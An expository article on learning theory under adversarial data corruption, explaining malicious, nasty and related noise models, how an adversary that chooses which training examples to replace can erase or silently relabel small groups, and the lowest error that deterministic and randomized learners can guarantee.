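# Adversarial selection of training points and the erasure of small groups from poisoned datasets

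## Training data, corruption models and small groups

Machine learning algorithms learn from a training set of labelled examples. In adversarial selection of training points, an attacker corrupts this set by choosing both the false examples and the genuine examples they replace. The choice of which examples to replace matters most for small groups. An attacker who alters 2% of a training set at random positions alters about 2% of any group within it, but one who chooses the positions can remove every example of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

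Two fields study the problem. Computational learning theory examines how much data and computing time an algorithm needs for its predictions to be provably accurate. Robust statistics examines how well one can estimate a quantity, such as a mean, when part of the sample is bad. The two fields use different names for the same kinds of corruption.

### Learning from examples

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an instance (an image, an email, a row of measurements) and y is its label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses photographs of animals labelled "cat" or "dog". Classification with two possible labels is called binary, and most of the theory concerns this case. The target function c gives each instance its correct label and belongs to a set of rules called the concept class C. A learner is given C but not c, and it uses the training set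 to produce a hypothesis h, its own rule for labelling instances.

Instances come from a probability distribution D. A clean training set consists of n independent draws from D, each with its correct label. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

This formula uses the true D and c, however badly an adversary has corrupted the training set. Some work on noisy labels instead measures error against the corrupted labels. That standard is much easier to meet, because a hypothesis that reproduces the adversary's false labels counts as correct.

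Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the simplest general strategy for a learner, chooses the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. This function assigns one fixed label to each instance. A learner may also return a randomized hypothesis, which gives a probability for each label. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) compares this to weather prediction, where a probability of rain is more useful than a plain yes or no.

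How much data a learner needs depends on how flexible the concept class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of instances that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the class of thresholds on the number line, where each function labels a number positive if it is at least t and negative otherwise. A single number can get either label, depending on t. With two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no threshold makes the smaller one positive and the larger one negative, so the VC dimension is 1. If the class consists of intervals, with positive labels inside and negative labels outside, all four patterns on two numbers are possible. With three numbers, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

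Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines when a learner succeeds. An algorithm PAC learns a class with accuracy ε and confidence δ if, for every target function in the class, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε for details of the target that a finite sample does not settle. Without corruption or a limit on computing time, a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. An efficient learner must also finish in time polynomial in the size of an instance and the other parameters.

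In distribution-independent learning, the guarantee must hold for every distribution D, and the learner is not told which one applies. In fixed-distribution learning, the guarantee need only hold for one known distribution, often the uniform distribution over strings of d bits. Because D determines how often each kind of instance should appear, a learner that is given D can detect when one kind appears too rarely. If the learner must work for every D, it cannot tell whether an adversary deleted a group or the group never existed.

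### Three ways in which corruption models differ

The mildest standard model is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988. Each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. Adversarial models replace some or all of this randomness with an adversary's choices, which aim to make the learner fail. These models differ in what the adversary may change, whether chance or the adversary picks the affected examples, and what the adversary knows when it acts. The corruption rate η sets how much of the data it can corrupt.

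In some corruption models, the adversary can change only labels. It can only add examples under additive contamination, and only remove genuine ones under subtractive contamination. The strongest models allow it to replace whole examples, which combines a removal with an addition.

Who picks the examples is the difference between malicious and nasty noise. Under malicious noise the training set comes into being one example at a time:

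1. A coin that lands heads with probability η decides whether the adversary may act.
2. On tails, the learner gets a genuine example from D with its correct label.
3. On heads, the adversary supplies any instance with any label.

Suppose that in a sample of ten the coin lands heads at positions 4, 5, 6 and 10. The adversary can fill those four positions as it likes but cannot change the other six. Because the coin does not depend on what the examples contain, the remaining genuine examples are a smaller random sample from D, with each group present in roughly its proper proportion. For this reason, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe malicious noise as additive.

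Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all n genuine examples before choosing a fraction η of them to replace with anything it likes. If it can replace four examples in the same sample of ten, it could choose positions 4, 5, 6 and 10, or the four examples most informative about some part of the target. The remaining examples may no longer be a fair sample. A nasty adversary can always imitate a malicious one by tossing coins to select its positions, so a learner that withstands nasty noise at rate η also withstands malicious noise at rate η.

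Adversaries also differ in what they know. An adaptive adversary sees the drawn sample before corrupting it. An oblivious adversary must choose its change to the distribution beforehand, and the learner's sample is then drawn from the altered distribution. A malicious adversary falls between the two because it knows the examples so far but not the later ones. Blanc and colleagues also define a strong malicious adversary, which sees the whole sample and all the coin tosses before it acts but can still corrupt only the positions where the coin landed heads. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker also knows the test example on which it wants the learner to fail.

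TV noise is the oblivious counterpart of nasty noise. It is named after total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If an adversary moves 3% of the probability from one set of instances to another, the old and new distributions are at distance 0.03. Under TV noise at rate η, the adversary chooses a distribution within distance η of the clean one, and the learner's examples are drawn from it.

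The table lists the main models. In all of them, we can assume that the adversary knows D, the target function and the learning algorithm, because the guarantees must hold in the worst case.

| Model | What may change | Who picks the affected examples | What the adversary sees of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Whole examples | Chance, with probability η for each example | The examples so far |
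| Nasty noise | Whole examples | The adversary | All of it |
| TV noise | Whole examples, through the distribution | The adversary alters the distribution; chance draws the sample | Nothing |
| Agnostic noise | Labels only | The adversary fixes a false labelling rule; chance draws the instances | Nothing |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels only | The adversary | All of it |
| Huber contamination | Additions only | Chance decides which draws come from the adversary's distribution | Nothing |
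| Adaptive additive contamination | Additions only | All genuine examples stay | All of it |
| Oblivious subtractive contamination | Removals only | The adversary rules out part of the distribution; chance draws from the rest | Nothing |
| Adaptive subtractive contamination | Removals only | The adversary | All of it |

In Huber contamination, which is oblivious, the learner's examples come from the mixture (1 − η)D + ηE, where the adversary chooses the distribution E. In oblivious subtractive contamination, they come from D conditioned on an event of probability 1 − η, so the adversary removes a share η of the distribution. In agnostic noise, which is also oblivious, the adversary commits to a labelling rule f that differs from the target with probability at most η over the instances, and the learner sees pairs (x, f(x)).

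An oblivious adversary never selects individual training examples, but under TV noise or subtractive contamination it chooses which kinds of example become rare. Under malicious noise or Huber contamination, it has no such control over genuine data.

### History and names

The additive model is the oldest. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964 for statistical estimation. Valiant (1985) introduced malicious errors to PAC learning in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, a year after the noise-free model appeared. Kearns and Li (1988) took up the malicious-error model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors (Extended Abstract)* and published the full paper in the SIAM Journal on Computing in 1993. In it, they gave the adversary unlimited computing power and access to the full history of the learner's computation, and looked for general bounds on the error rate that any learner can tolerate.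 Their learner drew positive and negative examples from separate sources, as was common at the time. Later presentations use a single source.

Agnostic learning followed in the early 1990s, in work by Haussler and by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. Then Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, let the adversary see the sample and choose which examples to corrupt. They presented the model as a generalization of the earlier kinds of noise. The journal version appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2002.

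General results comparing nasty noise with malicious noise took much longer. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that nobody had shown whether a learner's probability of success could be raised efficiently under nasty noise, a routine step in noise-free learning, and proved that it can. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of the role of adaptivity. It treats the type of corruption and the adversary's knowledge as two separate properties of a model.

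Corruption models often have several names in this literature. Blanc and Valiant (2024) point out in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that what learning theorists call nasty noise is what statisticians call strong contamination. It is also called "nasty sample noise" and "bounded contamination". TV noise is also called "general, non-adaptive contamination". "Data poisoning" is more confusing because its meaning varies. In the 2022 paper, Blanc and colleagues use it for the adaptive additive model, in which the attacker can only insert examples. Diochnos classifies an attack as poisoning if the attacker selects its targets and has a set budget, which makes nasty noise a poisoning attack despite its name.

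Papers also define the adversary's budget differently. Some let a nasty adversary change at most ηn examples, rounded down. Others, beginning with Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, require only that the number of changes follow a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, as does the number of examples the adversary controls under malicious noise. The difference hardly matters for large samples. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the fixed budget is 500 changes, while the binomial count has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22. The binomial version gives the adversary a little extra freedom, since it can make more changes on the samples where they do the most damage.

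The choice between a fixed and a binomial budget can matter for small samples. In an example from the 2022 paper, every genuine data point is a 0, the corruption rate is 0.1 and the sample has ten points. An adaptive adversary with a fixed budget can plant only a single 1. An oblivious adversary can commit to a distribution that produces a 1 with probability 0.1, so about 26% of samples contain two or more 1s. Under the fixed budget, the adaptive adversary therefore cannot reproduce everything the oblivious one does, even though it sees the sample. A binomial budget removes this anomaly.

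### Small groups and average error

A group is a set of instances, such as emails in a particular language, patients with a rare condition, or even a single recurring instance. Its mass p is the probability that a clean example belongs to it, so a clean training set of n examples contains pn members of the group on average. For a group with p = 0.01, the expected count in a training set of 10,000 is 100, and the actual count usually falls between 80 and 120. Whether a group counts as small here depends on the corruption rate η, and the groups at risk are those whose mass is close to η or below it.

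A group can also be missing by chance. The probability that a clean sample contains none of its members is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% group, that is about 37% with 100 examples but about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 examples. So if such a group is absent from a large dataset, that is strong evidence of corruption, at least to someone who knows the group exists and how common it should be.

Average error is a poor guide to how a hypothesis performs on a small group. The overall error is a weighted sum:

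error(h) = p × (error within the group) + (1 − p) × (error outside it).

A model that is wrong on every member of a 1% group and right everywhere else is 99% accurate. A model that makes the same number of mistakes spread evenly over all instances has the same accuracy, but is wrong on only about 1% of the group. A clean test set of 1,000 examples would contain about ten members of the group, and ten mistakes would not look alarming unless somebody checked which examples the model got wrong.

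By the same sum, a PAC guarantee that the overall error is at most ε implies only that the error within a group of mass p is at most ε/p. With ε = 0.02, that bound is 20% for a group with mass 0.1. For a group with mass 0.01 it is 200%, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. On clean data, collecting more examples can bring ε well below p. Under malicious or nasty noise this stops working, because the error that a learner can guarantee has a floor proportional to the corruption rate η, and more data at the same rate does not lower it.

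## How choosing the examples erases a small group

In a clean training set of 100,000 examples, a corruption rate of 2% gives the adversary 2,000 corruptions, and a group with mass 1% has about 1,000 members. Suppose the correct label for the whole group is positive, and the concept class also contains a function that agrees with the target everywhere except on this group, which it labels negative. Examples from outside the group fit both functions equally well, so the learner can find the group's correct label only from the group's own examples.

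### What 2,000 corruptions can do

Under nasty noise, the adversary finds all 1,000 members of the group in the training set and replaces them, so no genuine example of the group remains. It chooses the replacements, which could be the same instances with negative labels or correctly labelled examples of some common kind. It still has 1,000 corruptions for other purposes.

Under malicious noise, coin tosses pick about 2,000 of the 100,000 positions, and only about 20 of these hold members of the group. The other 980 or so genuine members reach the learner whatever the adversary does. The whole group could disappear only if the coin tosses picked all 1,000 of its positions, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹. The adversary can still fill its 2,000 positions with negative examples of the group, which outnumber the genuine ones two to one. ERM then labels the group negative, because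 that makes about 980 mistakes on the training set, while the correct label makes about 2,000.

A group with mass 3% has about 3,000 members, too many for the nasty adversary to erase. But the adversary can relabel 1,500 of them, so that the learner gets 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative examples, with 500 corruptions left. Under malicious noise, chance removes about 60 members, and the adversary can add at most 2,000 false examples to the remaining 2,940, so the correct label keeps its majority.

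The table shows what the learner gets if the adversary spends its whole budget on giving one group the wrong label.

| Group mass | Members in the clean sample | Under nasty noise | Under malicious noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 genuine, 2,000 false | 980 genuine, 2,000 false |
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,000 genuine, 2,000 false | 2,940 genuine, 2,000 false |
| 5% | 5,000 | 3,000 genuine, 2,000 false | 4,900 genuine, 2,000 false |

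### The thresholds for erasure and for a tie

The same counting works for any sample size n. A group of mass p has about pn members and a nasty adversary has about ηn corruptions, so it can erase the group if pn ≤ ηn, that is, if

p ≤ η.

Malicious noise has no such threshold. Each genuine member of the group survives with probability 1 − η, so about (1 − η)pn remain, however small p is.

To produce a tie, a nasty adversary relabels k members, which leaves pn − k correct labels and k false ones. The two counts are equal when k = pn/2. This is within the budget if pn/2 ≤ ηn, or

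p ≤ 2η.

Relabelling is efficient because each corruption takes away a correct label and adds a false one. A malicious adversary can only add. It has about ηn false examples to set against the (1 − η)pn genuine ones, so it can force a tie if (1 − η)pn ≤ ηn, or

p ≤ η/(1 − η).

With η = 2%, a nasty adversary can erase groups of up to 2% and force a tie on groups of up to 4%, while a malicious adversary can force a tie on groups of up to about 2.04%. With η = 20%, these limits rise to 20%, 40% and 25%. At low corruption rates, choosing the examples therefore lets the adversary force a tie on groups almost twice as large.

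These thresholds are slightly inexact because the number of group members varies from sample to sample. In a sample of 100,000, a group with mass 2% has 2,000 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 44, so an adversary with exactly 2,000 corruptions can erase it in only about half of all samples. If the mass is 1.8%, 2,000 corruptions are almost always enough.

### Why a tie limits every learner

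ERM is only one way to choose a hypothesis, and a cleverer learner might hope to break the tie. Bshouty and colleagues proved that under nasty noise no learner can guarantee an error below 2η if it must output a deterministic hypothesis. Their argument needs only two functions in the concept class that agree on one instance and disagree on another. Call the disputed instance x\* and the undisputed one x₀. Let D give probability 2η to x\* and 1 − 2η to x₀, and consider two possible worlds:

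1. In the positive world, the target labels x\* positive. In the negative world, it labels x\* negative. Both targets give x₀ the same label.
2. In either world, the adversary tosses a fair coin for each copy of x\* in the clean sample and reverses the label if the coin lands heads.
3. Each example in the sample is a copy of x\* with probability 2η, and the adversary reverses half of these on average. The number of corruptions therefore follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, which is exactly the budget that the model allows.
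4. In both worlds, every copy of x\* now has a label that is positive or negative with equal probability. The training sets have the same distribution, so no test can tell the two worlds apart.
5. Let q be the probability that the learner's hypothesis labels x\* positive. Because the training sets have the same distribution, q is the same in both worlds.
6. The learner is wrong about x\* with probability q in the negative world and 1 − q in the positive world. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, and being wrong about x\* means an error of at least 2η.

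Neither more data nor unlimited computing time helps the learner, since the two worlds match at every sample size. Knowing D, η and the adversary's strategy does not help either, because all three are the same in both worlds.

The proof for malicious noise differs only in the numbers. D now gives x\* probability η/(1 − η), and the adversary supplies x\* with the wrong label at every position it controls. An example is a genuine copy of x\* with probability (1 − η) × η/(1 − η) = η, and a false copy also with probability η. The learner again receives both labels equally often in both worlds, so its error in one of them is at least η/(1 − η) with probability 1/2 or more. Kearns and Li proved this bound using a technique they named the method of induced distributions.

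Solving ε = η/(1 − η) for η shows that a learner aiming for error ε can tolerate malicious noise only up to a rate of ε/(1 + ε). *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) notes that this limit also applies to nasty noise, but the limit of Bshouty and colleagues is stricter. For a target error of 4%, it caps the rate of nasty noise at 2%, compared with about 3.85% for malicious noise.

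The classical lower bounds are therefore the two tie thresholds. Although they bound the average error, the proofs obtain them using a hypothesis that is always wrong on one small part of the data and right everywhere else.

The proofs put all the disputed probability on a single recurring instance, x\*, because a deterministic hypothesis must give that instance one label. If the group consists of many different instances, a learner that may output any function could label half of them positive and half negative, and would then be wrong on half the group in both worlds instead of on the whole group in one. A randomized hypothesis can split its predictions this way even on x\*, so its best guaranteed error is lower.

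### Contradictory labels, silent relabelling and absence

An adversary that attacks a small group can leave the data in three different states, and these give the learner different amounts of warning.

With **contradictory labels**, the learner gets the same instance with both labels. The target gives each instance only one label, so some of these examples must be false, though the learner may be unable to identify which. The malicious attack on the 1% group leaves 980 positive and 2,000 negative examples, and the conflict is plain if the group is a single recurring instance. If every member is different, as with 1,000 distinct photographs, no instance appears with both labels, and the learner can detect a conflict only if no function in the class fits the mixture.

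With **silent relabelling**, every member of the group has the wrong label. A nasty adversary can do this to any group with p ≤ η. The 1% group still has 1,000 members, all labelled negative, and the training set looks just like a clean one drawn with the other function as its target. A learner therefore can't detect the relabelling from the data, and one that fits the data perfectly will get the whole group wrong.

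Blanc and colleagues compare these two kinds of damage to errors in a transmitted message, in a proof where the labels of certain instances spell out a secret string of bits. A malicious adversary can add an example with the opposite label, which in effect replaces a bit with a question mark, so the learner can identify the lost bit. A nasty adversary can change a 1 to a 0 and leave no sign of the change. Coding theorists call the question mark an "erasure", but this is nearly the opposite of erasing a group, which leaves no sign that any data are missing.

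A learner can also remove this warning by discarding contradictory examples in pairs, a natural way to clean noisy data. Applied to the malicious attack on the 1% group, this removes all 980 positive examples along with 980 of the negative ones, and leaves 1,020 negative examples with no sign of a conflict. To get this result, a malicious adversary needs two false examples for each genuine one, one to cancel it and another to take its place, while a nasty adversary needs only the replacement.

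With **absence**, the training set contains no examples of the group, true or false. The adversary might fill the 1,000 empty positions with ordinary, correctly labelled examples in their usual proportions. A common group with mass 10% would then grow from about 10,000 members to about 10,100. This increase would be hard to notice because the count's standard deviation is about 95.

Removing a group's examples does not always harm the learner, because the remaining data may determine the group's labels. Suppose the target is a threshold that labels every number from 50 upwards positive. If the adversary removes all examples between 70 and 75, the positive examples at 60 still show that the missing ones are positive. If it removes those between 48 and 52, the learner cannot tell where in that gap the threshold lies. Relabelling can do harm in more places than removal, because the false labels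 contradict what the learner would otherwise infer from neighbouring examples.

The adversary can also fill the positions left by an erased group with false examples of another group. Suppose it uses all 2,000 corruptions to erase a group with mass 2% and fills the positions with false examples of a second group of the same size. The second group now has 2,000 genuine examples and 2,000 false ones. A deterministic learner may be wrong about both groups, for a total error of 4%, or 2η, which is the classical bound.

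### What the learner knows about the distribution

When the data is clean, the training examples and the test of accuracy come from the same distribution, so, as Kearns and Li explain, an instance that is very unlikely to appear in training adds very little to the error. With selective corruption, a group can be missing from training and still add noticeably to the error. Any group missing by chance from 100,000 clean examples almost certainly has a probability mass well below 0.1%, whereas with 2% nasty noise a missing group may have a mass of up to 2%.

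A distribution-independent learner cannot tell whether an adversary erased a group or the group was never in the distribution. Let D′ be the distribution D conditioned on the instance not belonging to the erased group. If the adversary replaces the erased examples with fresh draws from D′, the learner receives exactly what it would receive if D′ were the true distribution and nobody had corrupted anything. The learner must also succeed in that case, so it cannot treat the absence of a group as evidence of an attack. Blanc and colleagues use the same equivalence to prove that a learner for malicious noise can be made to withstand nasty noise. Removing part of a distribution produces another distribution, on which the learner's guarantee still holds. The guarantee does not cover the removed part, so the proof has to assume that the learner gets all of it wrong.

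Blanc gives a construction in which the learner can see that something is wrong but cannot locate most of the damage. Its formulas give the following average counts for a sample of 100,000 with η = 2%, if the domain has 1,003 instances:

- The clean sample contains 2,000 copies of one instance, the victim. It contains 1,904 copies of a second instance, the decoy, and 96 copies of each of the other 1,001.
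- The adversary removes all 2,000 genuine copies of the victim. In their place it puts 96 copies of the victim with the wrong label and 1,904 copies of the decoy with the wrong label.
- The learner gets 3,808 copies of the decoy with evenly split labels, and 96 copies of each of the other 1,002 instances, all with consistent labels.

The decoy's contradictory labels are obvious, but the victim now looks like any of the 1,001 ordinary instances. Even a learner that knows how the attack works, and knows that exactly one of the 1,002 instances has the wrong label, can only guess which one, although that instance makes up 2% of the true distribution.

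A learner that knows D would find the victim immediately, because an instance that should appear 2,000 times appears only 96 times. Blanc's fixed-distribution learner uses such discrepancies to calculate how many corruptions each candidate target would require. Take a candidate c and any set F of instances. The adversary must have corrupted a share of the sample of at least roughly

(share of examples that c mislabels or that lie in F) − D(F).

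In a clean sample with target c, the first term would be close to D(F), since c would mislabel nothing, and each corruption changes that term by at most 1/n. The learner can try different sets F and use the largest value it finds. It can rule out a candidate if the required share is clearly above η.

A learner that knows D can detect that a small group is missing from its training sample, but it cannot determine the group's label. Suppose the 1% group is absent, and let F be everything outside the group. Every training example lies in F, while D(F) is 99%, so the adversary must have corrupted at least 1% of the sample. This minimum is the same for the function that labels the group positive and the one that labels it negative, since neither mislabels any training example.

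If the adversary silently relabels the group instead, the group still has the size that D predicts, so knowing D doesn't help the learner detect the change. The correct function disagrees with 1,000 examples, so it can be true only if 1% of the data was corrupted. The false function fits the data with no corruption. Both rates are within the 2% limit, so the learner can't rule out either function. The same holds for the 3% group with tied labels, where each function requires a corruption rate of 1.5%. For a 5% group with 2,000 relabelled members, the correct function requires 2% and the false one 3%, so the learner can reject the false one.

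Blanc shows that a learner can make these comparisons with a sufficiently large sample of trustworthy unlabeled instances instead of a complete description of D. The learner could use such a sample to find out that the 1% group exists and how common it is, but would still need trustworthy labels for some of its members to find the group's label.

### Erasing a group without seeing the sample

The nasty adversary in the worked example searched the training set for members of the group, but an adversary can erase a group without seeing any training examples. Under TV noise, it can commit in advance to the distribution D′, which never produces a member of the group, so none of the learner's 100,000 examples belong to it. The largest difference between D and D′ is in the probability of the group, which is p under D and zero under D′. Their total variation distance is therefore p, and TV noise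 permits the change if p ≤ η. Oblivious subtractive contamination allows the same attack.

The strong malicious adversary, conversely, sees the entire sample but cannot choose which examples to replace. Coin flips determine that, and they leave about 980 members of the 1% group in place. Seeing the sample may help an adversary exploit coincidences in a particular draw, but to erase a group it must control which genuine examples disappear.

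An oblivious adversary that can change only labels cannot remove a group, but it can relabel one undetected. Under agnostic noise, it commits to a labelling rule that is wrong on the whole group, which is allowed if p ≤ η. It can also force a tie on an instance of mass 2η by choosing a rule that labels that instance at random. This rule differs from the target with probability η, and the error bound for deterministic hypotheses is again 2η.

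Corruption can also fall on one group without anyone intending it. Kearns and Li noted that their results extend to a stronger model, in which the adversary may modify any fixed fraction of the sample. Their realistic example was "error bursts", in which transmission equipment malfunctions repeatedly for a short time. If a dataset arrives one group at a time, a burst that damages 2,000 consecutive examples out of 100,000 could destroy every example of a 1% group.

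## The lowest error a learner can guarantee

With enough data, ERM reaches the 2η error limit for deterministic hypotheses under nasty noise. A randomized hypothesis can achieve lower error. In April 2026, Blanc established the lowest error that randomized hypotheses can guarantee under malicious, nasty and label-only noise.

### Why ERM reaches 2η

Suppose a nasty adversary has corrupted 2,000 of 100,000 training examples.

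1. The target makes at most 2,000 mistakes on the training set, because it is right about every genuine example.
2. ERM chooses the function with the fewest mistakes, so its hypothesis also makes at most 2,000.
3. Now restore the 2,000 genuine examples that the adversary replaced. At worst, the hypothesis was right about all the false examples and is wrong about all the restored ones, which adds 2,000 mistakes.

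The hypothesis therefore makes at most 4,000 mistakes on the clean sample, a share of 2η. Under malicious noise the third step is unnecessary, because the 98,000 examples that the coin tosses left unchanged are a fair sample from D. 2,000 mistakes among them is a share of η/(1 − η), or 2.04%.

The VC dimension d determines how much data the learner needs for its mistakes on a clean sample to approximate its error on fresh draws. With a constant times d/ε² examples, the share of mistakes on the clean sample is within ε of the true error for every function in the class at once, including the one ERM picked after seeing the corrupted data. A learner that accepts a slightly larger multiple of η in its error bound, such as 2.1η + ε instead of 2η + ε, needs only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, d/ε² is 100,000 and d/ε is 1,000.

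The number of examples a learner needs must grow as the noise rate approaches the limit. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved the first nontrivial lower bound on this number under malicious noise, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where ε here is the total error the learner aims for and Δ is the gap between the actual noise rate and the highest rate at which that error is achievable.

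### What a randomized hypothesis gains

The deterministic limit comes from the tied instance of mass 2η. A hypothesis that labels this instance by a fair coin toss is wrong half the time whichever label is correct, so its error is only η. Blanc calls the classical bound unsatisfactory because the adversary may produce random labels while the learner has to answer with fixed ones.

The table gives the lowest errors that learners can guarantee. Each learner adds to this an excess error ε that shrinks with more data. An ERM oracle is a subroutine that takes any dataset and returns the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on it. A learner that makes few calls to the oracle is about as fast as ERM for that class. The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors, and Õ(·) also leaves out logarithmic ones.

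| Corruption | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomized hypothesis | The two errors at η = 2% | Labelled examples for the randomized learner | Calls to the ERM oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 2.04% and 1.02% | O(d/ε²) | O(1/ε) |
| Nasty noise, distribution-independent | 2η | 3η/2 | 4% and 3% | O(d/ε²) | O(1/ε) |
| Nasty noise, fixed distribution | 2η | η | 4% and 2% | O(d/ε²) | No efficient learner known |
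| Labels only (agnostic or nasty classification noise) | 2η | η | 4% and 2% | Õ(d/ε⁴) | O(1/ε²) |

Where an efficient learner exists, it can again use fewer examples if its error is allowed to be a slightly larger multiple of η. With Õ(d/ε) examples, it can reach an error of 0.51 · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, 1.51η under distribution-independent nasty noise and 1.01η when only labels change, plus ε in each case.

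The result for malicious noise resolves a question open since 1999. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown that no learner can guarantee an error below ½ · η/(1 − η). Their strategy for approaching this limit was based on memorizing labels and needed a sample larger than the whole domain. With a sample size linear in the VC dimension, their learner reached 6/7 of the deterministic error, but it had to solve a combinatorial problem that an ERM oracle did not seem to make easier.

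### The learner for malicious noise

The two labels are +1 and −1. Blanc's learner first finds a function h̄ that gives each instance x a value between −1 and 1, then labels x positive with probability (1 + h̄(x))/2. For example, it labels an instance positive with probability 50% if the value is 0 and 75% if the value is 0.5.

**The linear loss.** If the learner knew which examples were genuine, it could simply fit those. Since it doesn't, it looks for one hypothesis that would do well whichever function c in the class were the target. For each c, define the loss as the average over the training set of

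c(x)y · (2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

The formula is easier to read one example at a time. If c agrees with the label y, the example contributes 2 − 2h̄(x)y, which is four times the probability that the hypothesis gets y wrong. If c disagrees with y, the two terms containing h̄ cancel and the example contributes −2. A loss of zero or less therefore means that

(expected mistakes on the examples that c fits) ≤ ½ × (number of examples that c does not fit).

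Now let c be the true target. It fits every genuine example, so it can fail to fit only the ηn false ones. In expectation, the hypothesis therefore makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the (1 − η)n genuine examples, or at most a fraction ½ · η/(1 − η) of them. The loss does not contain η, so the learner does not need to know the corruption rate.

In one example of a tie, an instance has 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative examples, and the class contains two functions that disagree only on that instance. If the hypothesis labels the instance positive with probability q, the condition is 2,000(1 − q) ≤ 1,000 for the function that labels it positive and 2,000q ≤ 1,000 for the other, so only q = ½ satisfies both.

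Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes it easier to show that one hypothesis can satisfy such a condition for every function c in a large class. The theorem applies to a game in which the learner picks a hypothesis and an opponent picks c to make the loss large. If the learner can keep the average loss at or below zero whatever probabilities the opponent announces in advance for picking each c, then some mixture of hypotheses keeps the loss at or below zero against every c.

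Suppose, then, that the opponent has announced its probabilities. For an instance x, let t be the average of c(x) under them, so that t = 0.5 means three quarters of the functions, by weight, vote positive. The learner sets h̄(x) = g(t) for some fixed function g. The average loss on an example with label y is then

2ty − g(t)(t + y).

This is at most zero for y = +1 if g(t) ≥ 2t/(1 + t), and for y = −1 if g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t). Any g between these two curves works for every dataset. At t = 0.5, for example, the lower curve is at 0.67, so the hypothesis must label the instance positive with probability at least 83%, although only 75% of the votes are positive.

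**The mixture of majorities.** Both curves pass through zero with slope 2, so g must have slope 2 there as well. Picking one function at random according to the opponent's probabilities gives a slope of only 1. A majority vote among several independently picked functions amplifies a small lead, giving a slope of 1.5 for three functions, 1.875 for five and about 2.19 for seven. Seven is the fewest functions whose majority vote has a slope of at least 2. To bring the slope down to exactly 2, the learner uses the majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single function with probability 3/19. At t = 0.5, the resulting hypothesis labels the instance positive about 90% of the time.

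Keeping the vote small limits the amount of data needed. The set of all majorities of k functions from the class has VC dimension O(dk log k), which is O(d) for k = 7. A hypothesis built from such majorities therefore needs only O(d/ε²) examples to perform as well on fresh data as on the genuine training examples.

**The search.** Trying every mixture would take far too long. The learner instead improves one mixture of functions step by step:

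1. Start with any function in the class as the whole mixture.
2. Compute t for each instance from the current mixture, and set h̄(x) = g(t).
3. Find the function c with the largest loss. This is the function that best fits the training set when each example has weight 2 − h̄(x)y. The weight is 1 if the hypothesis is certain to get the example right and 3 if it is certain to get it wrong. The learner resamples the examples in proportion to these weights and passes the new dataset to the ERM oracle.
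4. If even this loss is at most ε, stop and output the hypothesis. Otherwise add c to the mixture with weight 2/(s + 2), where s is the number of the round, and return to step 2.

The search ends after O(1/ε) rounds. Blanc proves this by showing that each round is a step of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard convex optimization method.

### Why nasty noise costs another η

The same algorithm achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. It still makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the genuine examples that remain, but these are no longer a fair sample. The proof therefore adds back the ηn examples that the adversary replaced and assumes that the hypothesis gets all of them wrong, which brings the total to 3ηn/2. The bound also follows from an earlier method for converting malicious-noise learners, but Blanc's direct proof shows that less data is enough.

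The attack with a victim and a decoy shows that the assumption about the restored examples cannot be made less pessimistic. At η = 2%, the decoy has evenly split labels and a true mass of 1.904%. The victim has a true mass of 2% but appears only 96 times, as often as each of the 1,001 ordinary instances, and always with the wrong label.

The concept class can label the 1,003 instances in every possible way, and the target is chosen at random from these labellings, so the label of one instance gives no information about the label of another. On the decoy, the expected error is half of 1.904%, or 0.952%, whatever the learner does. If the learner accepts the labels of the other 1,002 instances, it gets the victim completely wrong, which adds 2% and brings the total expected error to 2.952%.

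The learner could hedge by going against each of those 1,002 labels with probability r. This would reduce the error on the victim by 2% × r but add about 96% × r on the ordinary instances, so accepting the labels is better. Hedging helps only if η exceeds one third, and then the best strategy is to toss a coin for every instance, which gives an error of 50%.

As the number of instances grows, the error in this example approaches 3%. In general, the lower bound is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, so it is tight only when d is large compared with 1/η. At η = 2%, the construction requires a VC dimension of at least 51.

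### What knowledge of the distribution buys

A learner that knows D can detect that the victim is too rare. It cannot safely reverse the victim's label, because an adversary could also have left 96 genuine copies and removed the other 1,904. But it can guess the label at random, with equal odds, for the victim as well as for the decoy. This reduces the expected error from 2.95% to 1% + 0.952%, or about 1.95%.

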